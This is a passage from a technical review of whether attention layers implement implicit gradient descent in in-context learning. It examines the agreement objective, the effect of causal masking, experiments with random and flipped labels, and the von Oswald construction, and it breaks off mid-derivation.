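The agreement objective recovers the direction of the true weights $w$ only in special cases, for example when the inputs are spread evenly in all directions. Suppose $w=(1,1)$ and the inputs are $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with labels 2 and 1. The objective then favours the direction $2\cdot(2,0)+1\cdot(0,1)=(4,1)$, which is tilted towards the larger input. Scaled to the length of $w$, this is about $(1.37,0.34)$, whereas minimising squared error on the same examples recovers $(1,1)$ exactly.

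The size limit also supports a generalisation bound, a guarantee that a model fitted to a sample will do almost as well on new data. Let $\mathcal L(f)$ be the expected agreement loss of a dual model $f$, without the factor $1/\eta D$, on tokens drawn from some task. Let $\hat f$ be the model with the lowest average loss on $N$ such tokens, among those whose weights have size at most $B$. Ren and Liu prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ within the limit satisfies

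$$\mathcal L(\hat f)-\mathcal L(f)\;\le\;c\left(\frac{BRm}{N}\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}K}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}\right).$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $m$ is the number of entries in a value, $R$ bounds the lengths of the values and the model's outputs, and $K$ is the matrix of inner products between the vectors $\phi(k_i)$. If the keys have bounded length, the trace of $K$ grows no faster than $N$, so the extra terms shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt N$. Ren and Liu consider this consistent with the common finding that more demonstrations help.

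The bound is too general to explain that finding. It concerns agreement between values and outputs, not accuracy on labels, and it applies equally to a layer with random weights, for which extra demonstrations might have no effect. It assumes that tokens are drawn independently, but words in a text depend on one another. It also concerns the best model within the size limit, while attention corresponds to a single gradient step.

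### A different step for every query

The formula for $D$ contains the query, although the theorem calls $D$ a constant. Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Brewing Knowledge in Context*, write $D$ as the softmax's normalising sum and conclude that the learning rate is proportional to $1/D$. $D$ grows as more keys match the query well, so the step gets smaller.

The effect can be large. In the two-token example with the softmax restored, the query $(1,2)$ has scores 1 and 3, so $D=e^1+e^3\approx22.8$. The query $(0,0)$ has two scores of zero, so $D=2$. The dual model's weights are therefore about eleven times smaller for the first query. If we reused them for the second query, the dual model would output about $(0.09,0.13)$, while attention outputs the average of the values, $(1,1.5)$.

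No choice of $W$ avoids this. With two one-dimensional keys, 0 and 1, and matching values 0 and 1, the softmax output is the logistic curve $e^q/(1+e^q)$. The power series of this curve around zero converges only for $q$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. But $W\phi(q)$ is also a power series in $q$, and it must converge for every $q$ if the dual model is to give an output for every query. So no single dual model can match the layer on every query. This weakens the view that the model first learns a task from the demonstrations and then answers questions about it.

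Part of that picture survives because, for fixed demonstration tokens, the sum $\sum_i v_i\phi(k_i)^\top$ is the same for every query and only the factor $1/D$ changes. The demonstrations therefore set the direction of the step, and the query affects only its length. Less of the picture survives for the trace losses of Dherin and colleagues, where the query can also change the direction. One could also store the unscaled sum and divide by $D$ after applying it to each query, as Katharopoulos and colleagues do in their normalised linear attention, but descent on the agreement objective does not include that extra division.

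The starting weights contain $D$ as well, and this complicates their reading. Ren and Liu interpret $W_0$ as the zero-shot information, meaning what the layer has without demonstrations. Yet $D$ includes the demonstrations' scores. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the attention that falls on the demonstrations, and let $W_{\text{own}}$ be the weights that give the layer's output without them. Then

$$W_0=(1-\lambda)\,W_{\text{own}} .$$

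If the demonstrations take three quarters of the attention, $W_0$ is only a quarter of the true zero-shot weights. Adding demonstrations thus adds the pseudo-gradient and also shrinks what was there before, which doesn't happen in linear attention. To get both effects from one gradient step that starts at $W_{\text{own}}$, we have to add a penalty on large weights to the loss:

$$L(W)+\frac{\lambda}{2\eta}\lVert W\rVert^2 .$$

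This version has a minimum, where the model's output for the query $q$ is the attention-weighted average of only the demonstrations' values. The step moves the output a fraction $\lambda$ of the way there. The minimum is specific to that query, because $\lambda$ and $D$ both change with $q$. Whether reaching it would help with the task depends on what the values contain.

The attention output is a sum of two parts, one from the demonstrations and one from the other tokens. In Ren and Liu's version, the demonstrations supply the gradient and the other tokens supply the starting weights. Li and colleagues swap these roles. The output is the same either way, so the algebra doesn't determine which tokens are the training data.

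The gradient-descent interpretation is even harder to apply to a complete transformer layer. To include the MLP after attention, Ren and Liu replace each target $v_i$ with $W_Fv_i$, where $W_F$ depends on which of the MLP's hidden units are active. But which units are active depends on the attention output $h$, which the gradient step is supposed to produce, so the targets are unknown until the step has been computed.

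Ren and Liu model a stack of attention layers with one dual model per layer, each with its own starting weights, training pairs and loss. Twelve layers therefore correspond to one gradient step on each of twelve different losses. Each demonstration token also acts as a query when the layer updates that token's vector, so it has its own normaliser $D_i$. To recover the updated vectors, they subtract the starting model's output from the trained model's and multiply the difference by $D/D_i$.

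### The numerical check and the modified layers

Ren and Liu checked the theorem on a single attention layer trained for linear regression. Each prompt held 15 examples with eleven-dimensional inputs and one-dimensional labels, plus a query with its label set to zero. Because $\phi$ is infinite-dimensional, they approximated it with 1,200 random features in both the attention layer and the dual model. After 15 epochs of training on the demonstration pairs, the dual model's prediction matched the layer's output. The outputs also matched with cosine and exponential functions in place of linear ones, and with an MLP added.

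These results confirm the algebra, which nearly guaranteed them. They are a weak test of in-context learning because all the prompts in an experiment came from the same task, so a layer could store the answer in its weights during training and had little need to learn it from the demonstrations. When Ren and Liu tried a different task for each prompt, the layer's predictions became disordered.

Ren and Liu's modified layers are a more interesting test, since a change to the loss implies a change to attention. They added the penalty $\frac{\alpha}{2\eta}\lVert W\rVert^2$ to stop the loss from going to minus infinity. A positive $\alpha$ gives the loss a minimum, while a negative $\alpha$ makes it fall even faster as the weights grow. The layer they trained implements the penalty by subtracting $\alpha$ times each token's own value from its output, then rescaling the attention weights.

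The result went against the theory. On linear regression, positive values of $\alpha$ led to a worse final error, while negative values sped up training and ended about level with the unmodified layer. On the cosine task, negative values gave slightly faster training and a better final result. Ren and Liu acknowledge that this is "a little contrary" to their intention. They suggest that a suitable $\alpha$ makes the matrix of attention weights full-rank, so that it loses less information. But their supporting lemma covers small values of either sign, so it can't explain why the sign mattered.

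The experiment isn't a conclusive refutation either. The penalty should shrink a token's own contribution in proportion to its attention to itself, but the modified layer subtracts a fixed multiple of the token's value. With a negative $\alpha$, the layer adds a multiple of that value instead, much as a skip connection would, and skip connections often make training easier for reasons unrelated to this loss.

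They also tried the penalty in BERT, a 2018 language model, which they finetuned on four small language tasks. The scores below range from 0 to 100, with a different measure for each task, and higher is better.

| $\alpha$ | Grammaticality (CoLA) | Paraphrase (MRPC) | Sentence similarity (STS-B) | Entailment (RTE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 61.42 | 83.17 | 85.28 | 57.04 |
| −0.1 | 58.06 | 89.50 | 88.71 | 65.70 |
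| 0 (unmodified) | 56.82 | 90.24 | 88.29 | 68.23 |
| 0.1 | 58.34 | 90.59 | 88.12 | 64.98 |
| 0.5 | 27.01 | 83.56 | 85.25 | 59.93 |

The best value is negative on two tasks, positive on one and zero on another. If the missing minimum were a real handicap for attention, small positive values should have helped more consistently.

Two further modifications came from contrastive learning. One replaced the linear maps that produce keys and values with more complex ones. With the right settings, it beat unmodified BERT on all four language tasks, raising the entailment score from 68.23 to 71.12, but it also added parameters, which could account for the gain. The other subtracted the values of the tokens with the lowest attention scores, treating them as negative samples, the items that a contrastive method pushes apart. It slightly sped up training on linear regression with some settings, did worse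 than the unmodified layer on the cosine task, and beat BERT on only two of the four language tasks. These results show that the analogy can suggest designs to try, but not that trained attention layers work by reducing the agreement objective.

### The same objective in fast-weight research

Researchers who design linear attention layers reached the same loss from a different starting point. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that linear attention is formally equivalent to a design from the early 1990s. In that design, a slow network learns by gradient descent to program the "fast" weights of a second network by adding outer products to them. The paper describes the vectors in those products as "self-invented" patterns, which fits the point that the network generates the keys and values itself rather than receiving them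 as inputs and labels.

Later papers state the loss explicitly. Lai, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Linear Attention with Residual Learning*, treat the growing sum of outer products as a weight matrix $S$ that learns to map keys to values as tokens arrive. One gradient step on $-\langle Sk_t,v_t\rangle$, the negative inner product of the matrix's output with the new value, adds $v_tk_t^\top$ to $S$, which is the linear attention update. *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (2026) calls this loss the "negative correlation loss", and Sun, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FG²-GDN*, call it the "unbounded correlation objective".

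Sun, Hu and colleagues treat the missing residual as a practical defect. They note that $S$ keeps its shape but its entries can grow without limit, and that over long texts the stored pairs increasingly interfere with one another. The two-token example already shows this interference: reading out the first key, $(1,0)$, returns $(2,3)$ instead of its value $(2,0)$, because the second key overlaps with the first and contributes the extra 3. The usual remedy is the delta rule, which restores the residual by descending squared error.

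The key–value agreement loss is linear, so it has no curvature from which to derive a step size. With squared error, curvature determines how large a step can be before it overshoots. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) accordingly treats the scaling of steps on the inner-product objective as a way to keep magnitudes stable rather than a requirement of curvature.

So two groups with different aims agree on the loss. This is unsurprising, since the loss follows from the update in one line of algebra, and it isn't independent evidence that attention learns tasks this way. It is more informative that many of the designers, who know this loss underlies plain linear attention, replace it when they want a layer that stores associations accurately.

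### Lowering an energy by moving the query

Attention can also be read as descending a function that is bounded below, but this descent changes the query, not the memory. A Hopfield network stores patterns and retrieves one by repeatedly adjusting an input to lower its energy. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) gives a version whose energy, up to a constant, is $-\beta^{-1}\log\sum_i\exp(\beta\,k_i\cdot q)+\tfrac12\lVert q\rVert^2$, where $\beta$ is a positive scaling factor. The squared term keeps the energy bounded below. Each update replaces $q$ with the softmax-weighted average of the keys, and the paper proves that repeated updates bring the energy to a stationary level. This average is an attention output only if the values equal the keys. To get other values, the paper multiplies the result by another matrix after the update, which plays no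 part in lowering the energy. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) likewise states the match for a single head whose projection matrices are all the identity. *Attention as Intrinsic Optimizer* (Ren, Liu and two co-authors, 2025) applies a related energy to the token's whole vector and includes the skip connection. Its update is a gradient step only if $W_V$ is a multiple of $W_Q^\top W_K$, and the paper notes that the $W_V$ of a trained model often doesn't have this form.

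## Whether value vectors carry errors on the demonstration labels

The agreement objective fits any attention layer, but it does not measure the model's error on the demonstration labels. For the implicit step to reduce that error, the value vectors would have to behave like error signals, which depend on the model's current predictions.

With squared error, the error signal is $\eta(y-p)$, where $y$ is the target and $p$ the current prediction. For a target of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, a prediction of 0.6 gives a signal of 0.2 and a prediction of 1.2 gives −0.1. The signal shrinks as the prediction improves and changes sign when the prediction overshoots. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Its error signal is

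$$e=\eta\,\big(y-\text{softmax}(z)\big),$$

where $z$ lists the model's scores for the labels and $y$ has a 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6, that label's entry is $0.4\eta$, and at 0.99 it is $0.01\eta$. This entry approaches zero without changing sign.

A demonstration token's value, $W_Vx'_i$, depends only on the token's state $x'_i$ at the layer's input, so it can reflect a prediction only if $x'_i$ already contains one.

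### What causal masking rules out

In Dai and colleagues' account, the implicit weights start from $W_{\text{ZSL}}$, which comes from the unlabelled input. The demonstrations come before that input, so the causal mask hides it from them. The argument below is a derivation from these formulas, not an experimental finding.

1. The starting weights' prediction for demonstration token $i$ is $p_i=W_{\text{ZSL}}k_i=\sum_j v_j\,(k_j\cdot k_i)$, where $j$ runs over the tokens of the unlabelled input. A different unlabelled input generally gives a different $p_i$.
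2. Because of the mask, the demonstration's key $k_i$ and value $v_i$ stay the same whatever the unlabelled input contains. This holds in every layer.
3. Suppose that the update is a gradient step on a sum of losses $\ell_i(Wk_i)$, one per demonstration token, and that the same losses and learning rate apply to every unlabelled input. Matching values to error signals then requires $v_i=-\eta\,\nabla\ell_i(p_i)$.
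4. The left side of that equation is fixed while $p_i$ varies. The slope of $\ell_i$ must therefore be the same at every prediction that some unlabelled input can produce.

If those predictions fill a connected region, the loss there must be

$$\ell_i(p)=-\tfrac1\eta\,v_i\cdot p+\text{constant}.$$

This is again the agreement objective. Ren and Liu also took their starting weights from the unlabelled input, which nearly forced their loss to be linear.

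A one-dimensional case shows how squared error fails. Suppose a demonstration token has key 1 and value 0.6, and the learning rate is 1. Under squared error, the value must equal the target minus the prediction, so the target must be 0.8 if the review being classified gives a starting weight of 0.2, and 1.4 if it gives a starting weight of 0.8. This target can't be the demonstration's label, because it changes with the review being classified.

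Actual texts are discrete, so the possible predictions never fill a region. Squared error and cross-entropy can still be ruled out because both are convex, meaning that they never curve downwards. A convex loss with the same slope at two points is a straight line between them. Squared error is never straight between two different points, so two unlabelled inputs with different predictions are enough to rule it out. They also rule out cross-entropy, unless their scores differ only by a constant added to every label, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

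The third step also has a gap. Different sets of outer products can have the same sum, so the values might not have to match the error signals one by one. This makes no difference for convex losses, because a sum of convex functions is affine only if each function is. Letting the learning rate vary with the unlabelled input, as the softmax normaliser does, helps more. It can adjust the residual of a single demonstration in one dimension, but one shared factor generally can't adjust several residuals that change by different amounts.

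### Ways for a value to hold an error

The argument depends on the initial implicit weights. If they are zero, the squared-error gradient step for inputs $x_t$ and labels $y_t$ reduces to $\eta\sum_t y_tx_t^\top$, as in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023). The residual is then the label itself, so a value vector can serve as an error signal without containing a prediction.

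This escape works in Dai and colleagues' account only if we treat the demonstrations' contribution as the output of a separate model that starts from zero, to which the layer then adds $W_{\text{ZSL}}q$. But the step then no longer corrects the zero-shot model's mistakes, because a demonstration that model already gets right contributes as much as one it gets wrong. Starting from zero also makes it harder to say which loss the step reduces, since several losses give the same first step.

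The value matrix can also store a nonzero starting point, as in the least-squares case of Dherin and colleagues. The starting point is then part of the weights and is the same for every unlabelled input, so the mask poses no problem. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) restates an earlier construction of this kind by von Oswald and colleagues.

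Earlier layers could also put a prediction into the token. Suppose a demonstration's label is 1 and the first layer predicts 0.7. If that layer stores the difference, 0.3, in the token's state, the second layer can pass it on as the value. A language model already predicts each label at the position just before it, so a later layer could in principle copy this prediction to the label token and subtract it from the label.

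Under the mask, however, such a prediction can use only the stored weights and what comes before the label. The resulting errors depend on the order of the demonstrations, unlike those of a full-batch gradient step. Shen and colleagues argue from this difference that in-context learning is probably not equivalent to full-batch gradient descent, but their argument doesn't rule out a method that processes one demonstration at a time.

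Depth imposes a similar restriction, which *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) calls layer causality. When we finetune a whole model, the error signal for a middle layer comes back from the final output through all the later layers. But an attention value in that layer depends only on earlier layers, so any error it carries must concern a prediction the model has already formed at that depth, which may differ from its final answer.

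### How a label gets into the update

In constructions that put the input and label in one token, the value vector can depend on both. In ordinary text, the label follows the input, and the mask prevents the input's tokens from attending to it. The keys and values for the words of a film review are therefore the same whether the label that follows is "positive" or "negative". Changing the label can affect only the outer products that come from the label token and later tokens.

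In the first layer, even the label token's outer product contains nothing about the review. Apart from position information, each token's key and value there depend only on which token it is. If a prompt labels "dull plot" negative and "superb cast" positive, swapping the two labels leaves the same tokens in the prompt, so the first layer's pseudo-gradient is unchanged. It can reflect how often each label occurs, but not which review each label belongs to.

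For the pairing to matter, an earlier layer must copy information about the review into the label token or a later one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, found evidence of this by preventing label tokens from attending to the preceding text. Blocking this attention in the first five layers changed the models' answers substantially, but blocking it in the last five made little difference. In deeper layers, the final position's attention to each label token predicted well which label the model would choose.

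A deeper layer could then use a label token's key to represent the review and its value to represent the label. If we write $y_i$ for the label and $k_i$ for the key, linear attention gives

$$\sum_i y_i\,(k_i\cdot q),$$

a vote in which demonstrations similar to the new review count for more. This is also the output of one squared-error step from zero weights, so the same calculation can count as either a vote or gradient descent.

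### Experiments with random labels

In the formula for a step from zero, with the two labels coded as $+1$ and $-1$, reversing every label negates $\eta\sum_i y_ik_i$, and choosing labels by coin toss makes it zero on average. The effect on accuracy also depends on what the model would have predicted without the demonstrations. If that initial prediction is strong, a reversed step may weaken it without changing the answer.

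Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones from the same label set. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each with two ways of scoring answers, on up to 26 datasets. With 16 demonstrations, random labels usually lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks.

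In a smaller set of comparisons, Min and colleagues made every label wrong. Three of the four combinations of model and task type kept between 92% and 100% of the improvement that correct demonstrations brought. The fourth, GPT-J on classification, lost nearly 10% of its performance but still did better than without demonstrations. Using random English words as labels lowered performance more, by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format.

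If these improvements came mainly from a step towards the demonstration labels, wrong labels should have eliminated them. The results are good evidence against that explanation for these models and tasks. They are weaker evidence that labels have no effect, because labels can change a model's probabilities without changing its top answer. The labels could also have a smaller effect than the format does.

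In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) looked for such movements in the probabilities. They tested Llama and Falcon models with every number of demonstrations that fit in the prompt. Random labels lowered the log-likelihood that Llama-2-70B assigned to the correct answers on all nine tasks. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the Falcon models' log-likelihoods also fell, but only Falcon-40B had a sizeable drop in accuracy.

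Kossen and colleagues suggest several reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect. The earlier study did not measure probabilities, used only 16 demonstrations in its main comparison, and included just one model with more than 20 billion parameters. On some tasks, the models may also have been close to guessing, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

Kossen and colleagues also tested models on a task that none could have seen in training, which was to identify which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message. All but one of the models did better than chance, which required using the pairing of messages with names. This rules out the strongest reading of the random-label result, that models ignore the pairing altogether, but it doesn't show how they use it.

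### Flipped and misleading labels

Flipping the labels consistently is a sharper test than randomising them because it gives the model a new rule to learn. In experiments by Kossen and colleagues, models learned flipped labels well enough to beat guessing, but their confidence levelled off lower than with normal labels. When neutral labels such as A and B replaced the original ones, models learned either way of assigning them to the classes about equally easily. The difficulty with flipped labels therefore seems to come from the meanings of the original words.

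They also switched between normal and flipped labels partway through a prompt. After equal numbers of each, the models' predictions favoured the rule whose examples came later, nearer the unlabelled input. A full-batch gradient step would treat both rules alike. A series of steps could favour recent examples, and so could attention that gives nearby tokens more weight.

Later studies differ in how completely models adopted flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compared transformers with models that carry a running state through the text, and with hybrids of the two. Zamba2 and Mamba2 did only marginally better with correct labels than with random ones, yet all the models learned flipped labels on tasks about understanding a given text. A model that does almost as well with random labels may therefore still be able to follow the pairing of inputs and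 labels. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model also learned flipped labels for financial sentiment, but needed many more examples than to adopt a persona. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), in-context learning alone did very poorly on a task whose "yes" and "no" answers were reversed, while methods that included finetuning did much better.

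Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks, using up to eight demonstrations. The table gives three of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy means agreement with the true labels, even when the demonstrations have flipped labels.

| Task | No demonstrations | Eight correct | Eight flipped |
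|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| News topics (AG News) | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |

Krishna Kumar concludes that small models can't override the meanings of labels, citing a "semantic override rate" of zero. That rate counts predictions that match both the true label and its flipped version, which is impossible when the two differ. The accuracies support a weaker conclusion, that eight flipped examples on SST-2 cancelled most of a strong initial preference but didn't reverse it, as one would expect from a moderate step towards the wrong labels.

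The result for duplicate questions is harder to explain that way. Every demonstration had the wrong label, yet accuracy rose by 31 points. A step towards those labels should have lowered accuracy, so something else in the demonstrations must have helped more than the false labels hurt. The same model may therefore show both label-driven and label-independent effects, in proportions that vary by task.

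Misleading labels affect models most when the demonstrations agree with one another or when the model has nothing else to rely on. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) tested six models of up to 8 billion parameters, giving each one eight short descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat". The models then classified descriptions of dogs with at most 12% accuracy, compared with 51% to 86% when the demonstration labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but none when all eight were.

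Liu then replaced the labels with five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex". Across four models, these words together received 42% to 67% of the probability, while "dog" received less than 0.2%. A squared-error step from zero would produce a similar pattern, because it gives a score of zero to any label that appears in no demonstration. But so would a mechanism that only copies words from the label positions, and Liu favours that kind of explanation.

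In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) used tasks that models couldn't do better than chance without examples, such as working out which arithmetic operation a symbol stands for. They gave one demonstration an answer that followed a false rule. Accuracy fell by 16 points on average and by up to 58, and it still fell when seven of eight demonstrations were correct. Of the arithmetic answers that changed from right to wrong, 81% for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B followed the false rule.

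Most of the models' new answers moved towards the bad example. This is more informative than the drop in accuracy, because the answers would probably have been scattered if the bad example had only disrupted the models. The size of the effect also depended on the bad example's position in the prompt, so the demonstrations didn't contribute equally, whereas they would in a full-batch gradient step.

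### Votes, labels and residuals

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, had models classify political texts. For each text, they retrieved 8 to 20 similar examples as demonstrations and swapped two of the labels throughout, keeping the example texts and their order fixed. Some prompts also contained a codebook of written definitions that kept the labels' original meanings. The table shows how often a model that had chosen either label before the swap switched to the other one.

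| Model and prompt | Party platforms | Protests | Political violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, examples only | 45% | 64% | 70% |
| Mistral-7B, with codebook | 26% | 44% | 65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, examples only | 71% | 69% | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, with codebook | 9% | 20% | 79% |

These responses to the labels are large and specific, but Mishra and colleagues also tried choosing the most common label among the same retrieved examples. On party platforms and political violence, this vote achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that Mistral-7B gained from the examples. Swapping the labels would also change the result of this vote, even though voting involves no loss and computes no errors. High sensitivity to labels is therefore compatible with a step on a label-based loss, but doesn't show that the model takes one.

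A more precise version of this experiment would run into the same difficulty. Suppose we could read the value at a label token directly and see how it responds when the label changes from $y$ to $y'$. If the value held a squared-error residual, it would change by

$$\eta(y'-p)-\eta(y-p)=\eta(y'-y).$$

The prediction $p$ cancels, so a value that held only the label, scaled by $\eta$, would change by the same amount. The same holds for cross-entropy, whose error signal is also the label minus the prediction. Changing a label can therefore show that the label acts as a target, but not that the model subtracts its own prediction from it.

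To tell whether a value vector carries the label minus the model's prediction or only the label, one has to keep the label fixed and change how well the model already predicts it. If earlier demonstrations raise the prediction for a label of 1 from 0.5 to 0.9, the residual falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but a value vector that carries only the label stays the same.

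## Attention weights that make the step descend squared error

For a value vector to hold a real error on a label, the layer needs both the label and a prediction to compare it with. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues chose attention weights that provide both. With these weights, a layer of linear attention carries out exactly one step of gradient descent on the squared error of the demonstrations. They also trained small models on regression tasks to test whether training would produce the same weights.

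### One layer as one gradient step

Each demonstration is a single token that joins an input to its label, $(x_i,y_i)$. We can call the two parts the input slot and the label slot. The model to be fitted is linear, $Wx$, with starting weights $W_0$, and its loss on $N$ demonstrations is

$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N\lVert Wx_i-y_i\rVert^2 .$$

One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ adds

$$\Delta W=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (W_0x_i-y_i)\,x_i^\top .$$

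An attention layer can't change a stored matrix, but it can change tokens. So von Oswald and colleagues move the effect of the step from the weights to the labels. After the step, the error on example $i$ is

$$(W_0+\Delta W)x_i-y_i=W_0x_i-(y_i-\Delta W x_i).$$

Keeping the old weights and subtracting $\Delta W x_i$ from each label therefore leaves exactly the same errors as changing the weights. The following matrices make an attention layer do this, where $P$ multiplies the attention output before the layer adds it to the token:

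$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\W_0&-I\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\frac{\eta}{N}I .$$

The keys and queries keep the input and erase the label. The value has zeros in the input slot and $W_0x_i-y_i$ in the label slot. Token $j$ therefore receives

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\begin{pmatrix}0\\W_0x_i-y_i\end{pmatrix}(x_i\cdot x_j)=\begin{pmatrix}0\\-\Delta W x_j\end{pmatrix},$$

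which changes its label slot from $y_j$ to $y_j-\Delta W x_j$ and leaves its input alone.

The value is the starting model's prediction minus the label, which is the residual with its sign reversed. As in the derivation by Dai and colleagues, it is $W_V$ times a token, but here the token contains a target and $W_V$ contains a model that predicts it. The least-squares special case of Dherin and colleagues works the same way.

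The query token starts as $(x,-W_0x)$. The layer changes its label slot to $-(W_0+\Delta W)x$, and flipping the sign gives the updated model's prediction. Von Oswald and colleagues leave this token out of the keys and values because it has no true label to learn from. If $W_0$ is zero, the token's value vector is also zero, so the token can stay in.

### Errors that shrink from layer to layer

If a second layer has the same matrices, its values are

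$$W_0x_i-(y_i-\Delta W x_i)=(W_0+\Delta W)x_i-y_i .$$

These are the errors of the updated model, although $W_V$ still contains only $W_0$. The label slots have recorded the rest.

For example, the two demonstrations $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ follow the rule $y=2x$. The starting weight is 1 and the learning rate is 0.2. The query is $x=3$, so the right answer is 6.

| Layers applied | Label slots | Values in the next layer | Implicit weight | Prediction |
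|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 4 | −1, −2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.5, 3 | −0.5, −1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1.25, 2.5 | −0.25, −0.5 | 1.75 | 5.25 |
| 3 | 1.125, 2.25 | −0.125, −0.25 | 1.875 | 5.625 |

Each layer halves the remaining error because the values halve. The value matrix stays fixed, but the label slots move towards the starting model's predictions, 1 and 2, so the values shrink as the implicit model improves. If the values held only the original labels, they would stay the same, and every layer would add an equal amount to the implicit weight, as under the agreement objective.

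With $W_0=0$, however, the first layer's values are just the labels with their signs reversed. From the second layer onwards, the values contain a prediction that the model has worked out from the prompt.

The construction also relies on having no causal mask. Every demonstration token attends to all the demonstrations, including later ones, so all the label slots hold errors of the same updated model. With a mask, those errors would again depend on the order of the demonstrations.

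### What training found

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on prompts with 10 demonstrations. Each input had 10 entries drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and each label was a single number given by a random linear function without noise. Every training step used new functions, so the layer couldn't store the answers in its weights. The training loss was the squared error on the query alone.

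They compared this layer with the constructed one, using $W_0=0$ and the learning rate that worked best on 10,000 tasks. On another 10,000 tasks, they measured how far apart the two layers' predictions were and how similarly they responded to small changes in the query. Over five random seeds, the losses were the same and the responses were almost perfectly aligned.

Two methods can give similar predictions on familiar data and still work differently, so they made three further checks:

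- After correcting for a scaling factor that linear attention leaves undetermined, they averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones. The averaged layer had the same loss as both.
- They enlarged the inputs or the true weights beyond the training range. The trained layer and gradient descent performed equally well, and equally badly where the fixed learning rate was too large for the new inputs.
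- They applied the trained layer repeatedly, although training had used it only once. Both methods soon diverged, but when each update was scaled down to 0.75 of its size, their losses fell together for 50 steps.

The weight comparison is strong evidence about the single layer, but it only confirms a step from zero, where each value is a scaled label. Applying the layer repeatedly is more informative about residuals, because later updates use label slots that earlier ones have already changed. Training never rewarded the layer for changing the demonstrations' labels usefully, but the layer did so because the same matrices update every token.

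Placing an MLP before the attention layer extends the construction to nonlinear tasks. If the MLP turns an input $x$ into features $m(x)$, the attention layer can take a gradient step on the squared error of $Wm(x)$. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a block on sine waves, and its predictions closely resembled those of a network whose output layer had taken one gradient step.

### Joining an input to its label

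Prompts usually put an input and its label in separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore give a second construction for prompts in which the two alternate and every token carries a code for its position. The first layer matches each input token's query to the next token's position code and copies the label from that token. The resulting token contains both the input and its label, as the gradient step requires.

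To see whether training would find something similar, they trained a two-layer model on alternating tokens. It reached the loss of one gradient step, not two, which fits one layer copying and the other performing the gradient step. Training took about ten times as long as with joined tokens. Shortly before the loss dropped, the first layer's output at each token became highly sensitive to the next token but stayed insensitive to the others.

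This is good evidence of copying, but the result was less robust than the one for joined tokens. Training speed varied greatly between seeds, and training failed when every layer used linear attention, so the first layer needed a softmax. The copying also runs from a label back to the input before it, which a causal mask prevents. In a language model, the label token would have to collect information about the input instead, as Wang and colleagues observed.

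An earlier construction already handled separate tokens. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) showed that a transformer with MLPs can take one gradient step on squared error with weight decay. Weight decay adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss, so each step also shrinks the current $w$ by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$. The number of layers is fixed regardless of the input dimension $d$, but the width of the tokens must grow in proportion to $d$. The result shows that a transformer can represent this step, but von Oswald and colleagues point out that training might not find the transformer weights that implement it.

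### The best single layer

For one layer of linear attention, there is a proof that a gradient step is the best the layer can do. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, considered inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution, with labels $y_i=w\cdot x_i$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Each prompt has its own $w$, also from a standard Gaussian. They proved that any weights that minimise the training loss make the layer answer a query $x$ with

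$$\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x),$$

which is one squared-error step from zero.

The proof starts from the best possible predictor for this task, ridge regression. If the rows of $X$ are the inputs and the vector $y$ lists the labels, ridge regression uses the weights

$$\hat w=(X^\top X+\sigma^2I)^{-1}X^\top y .$$

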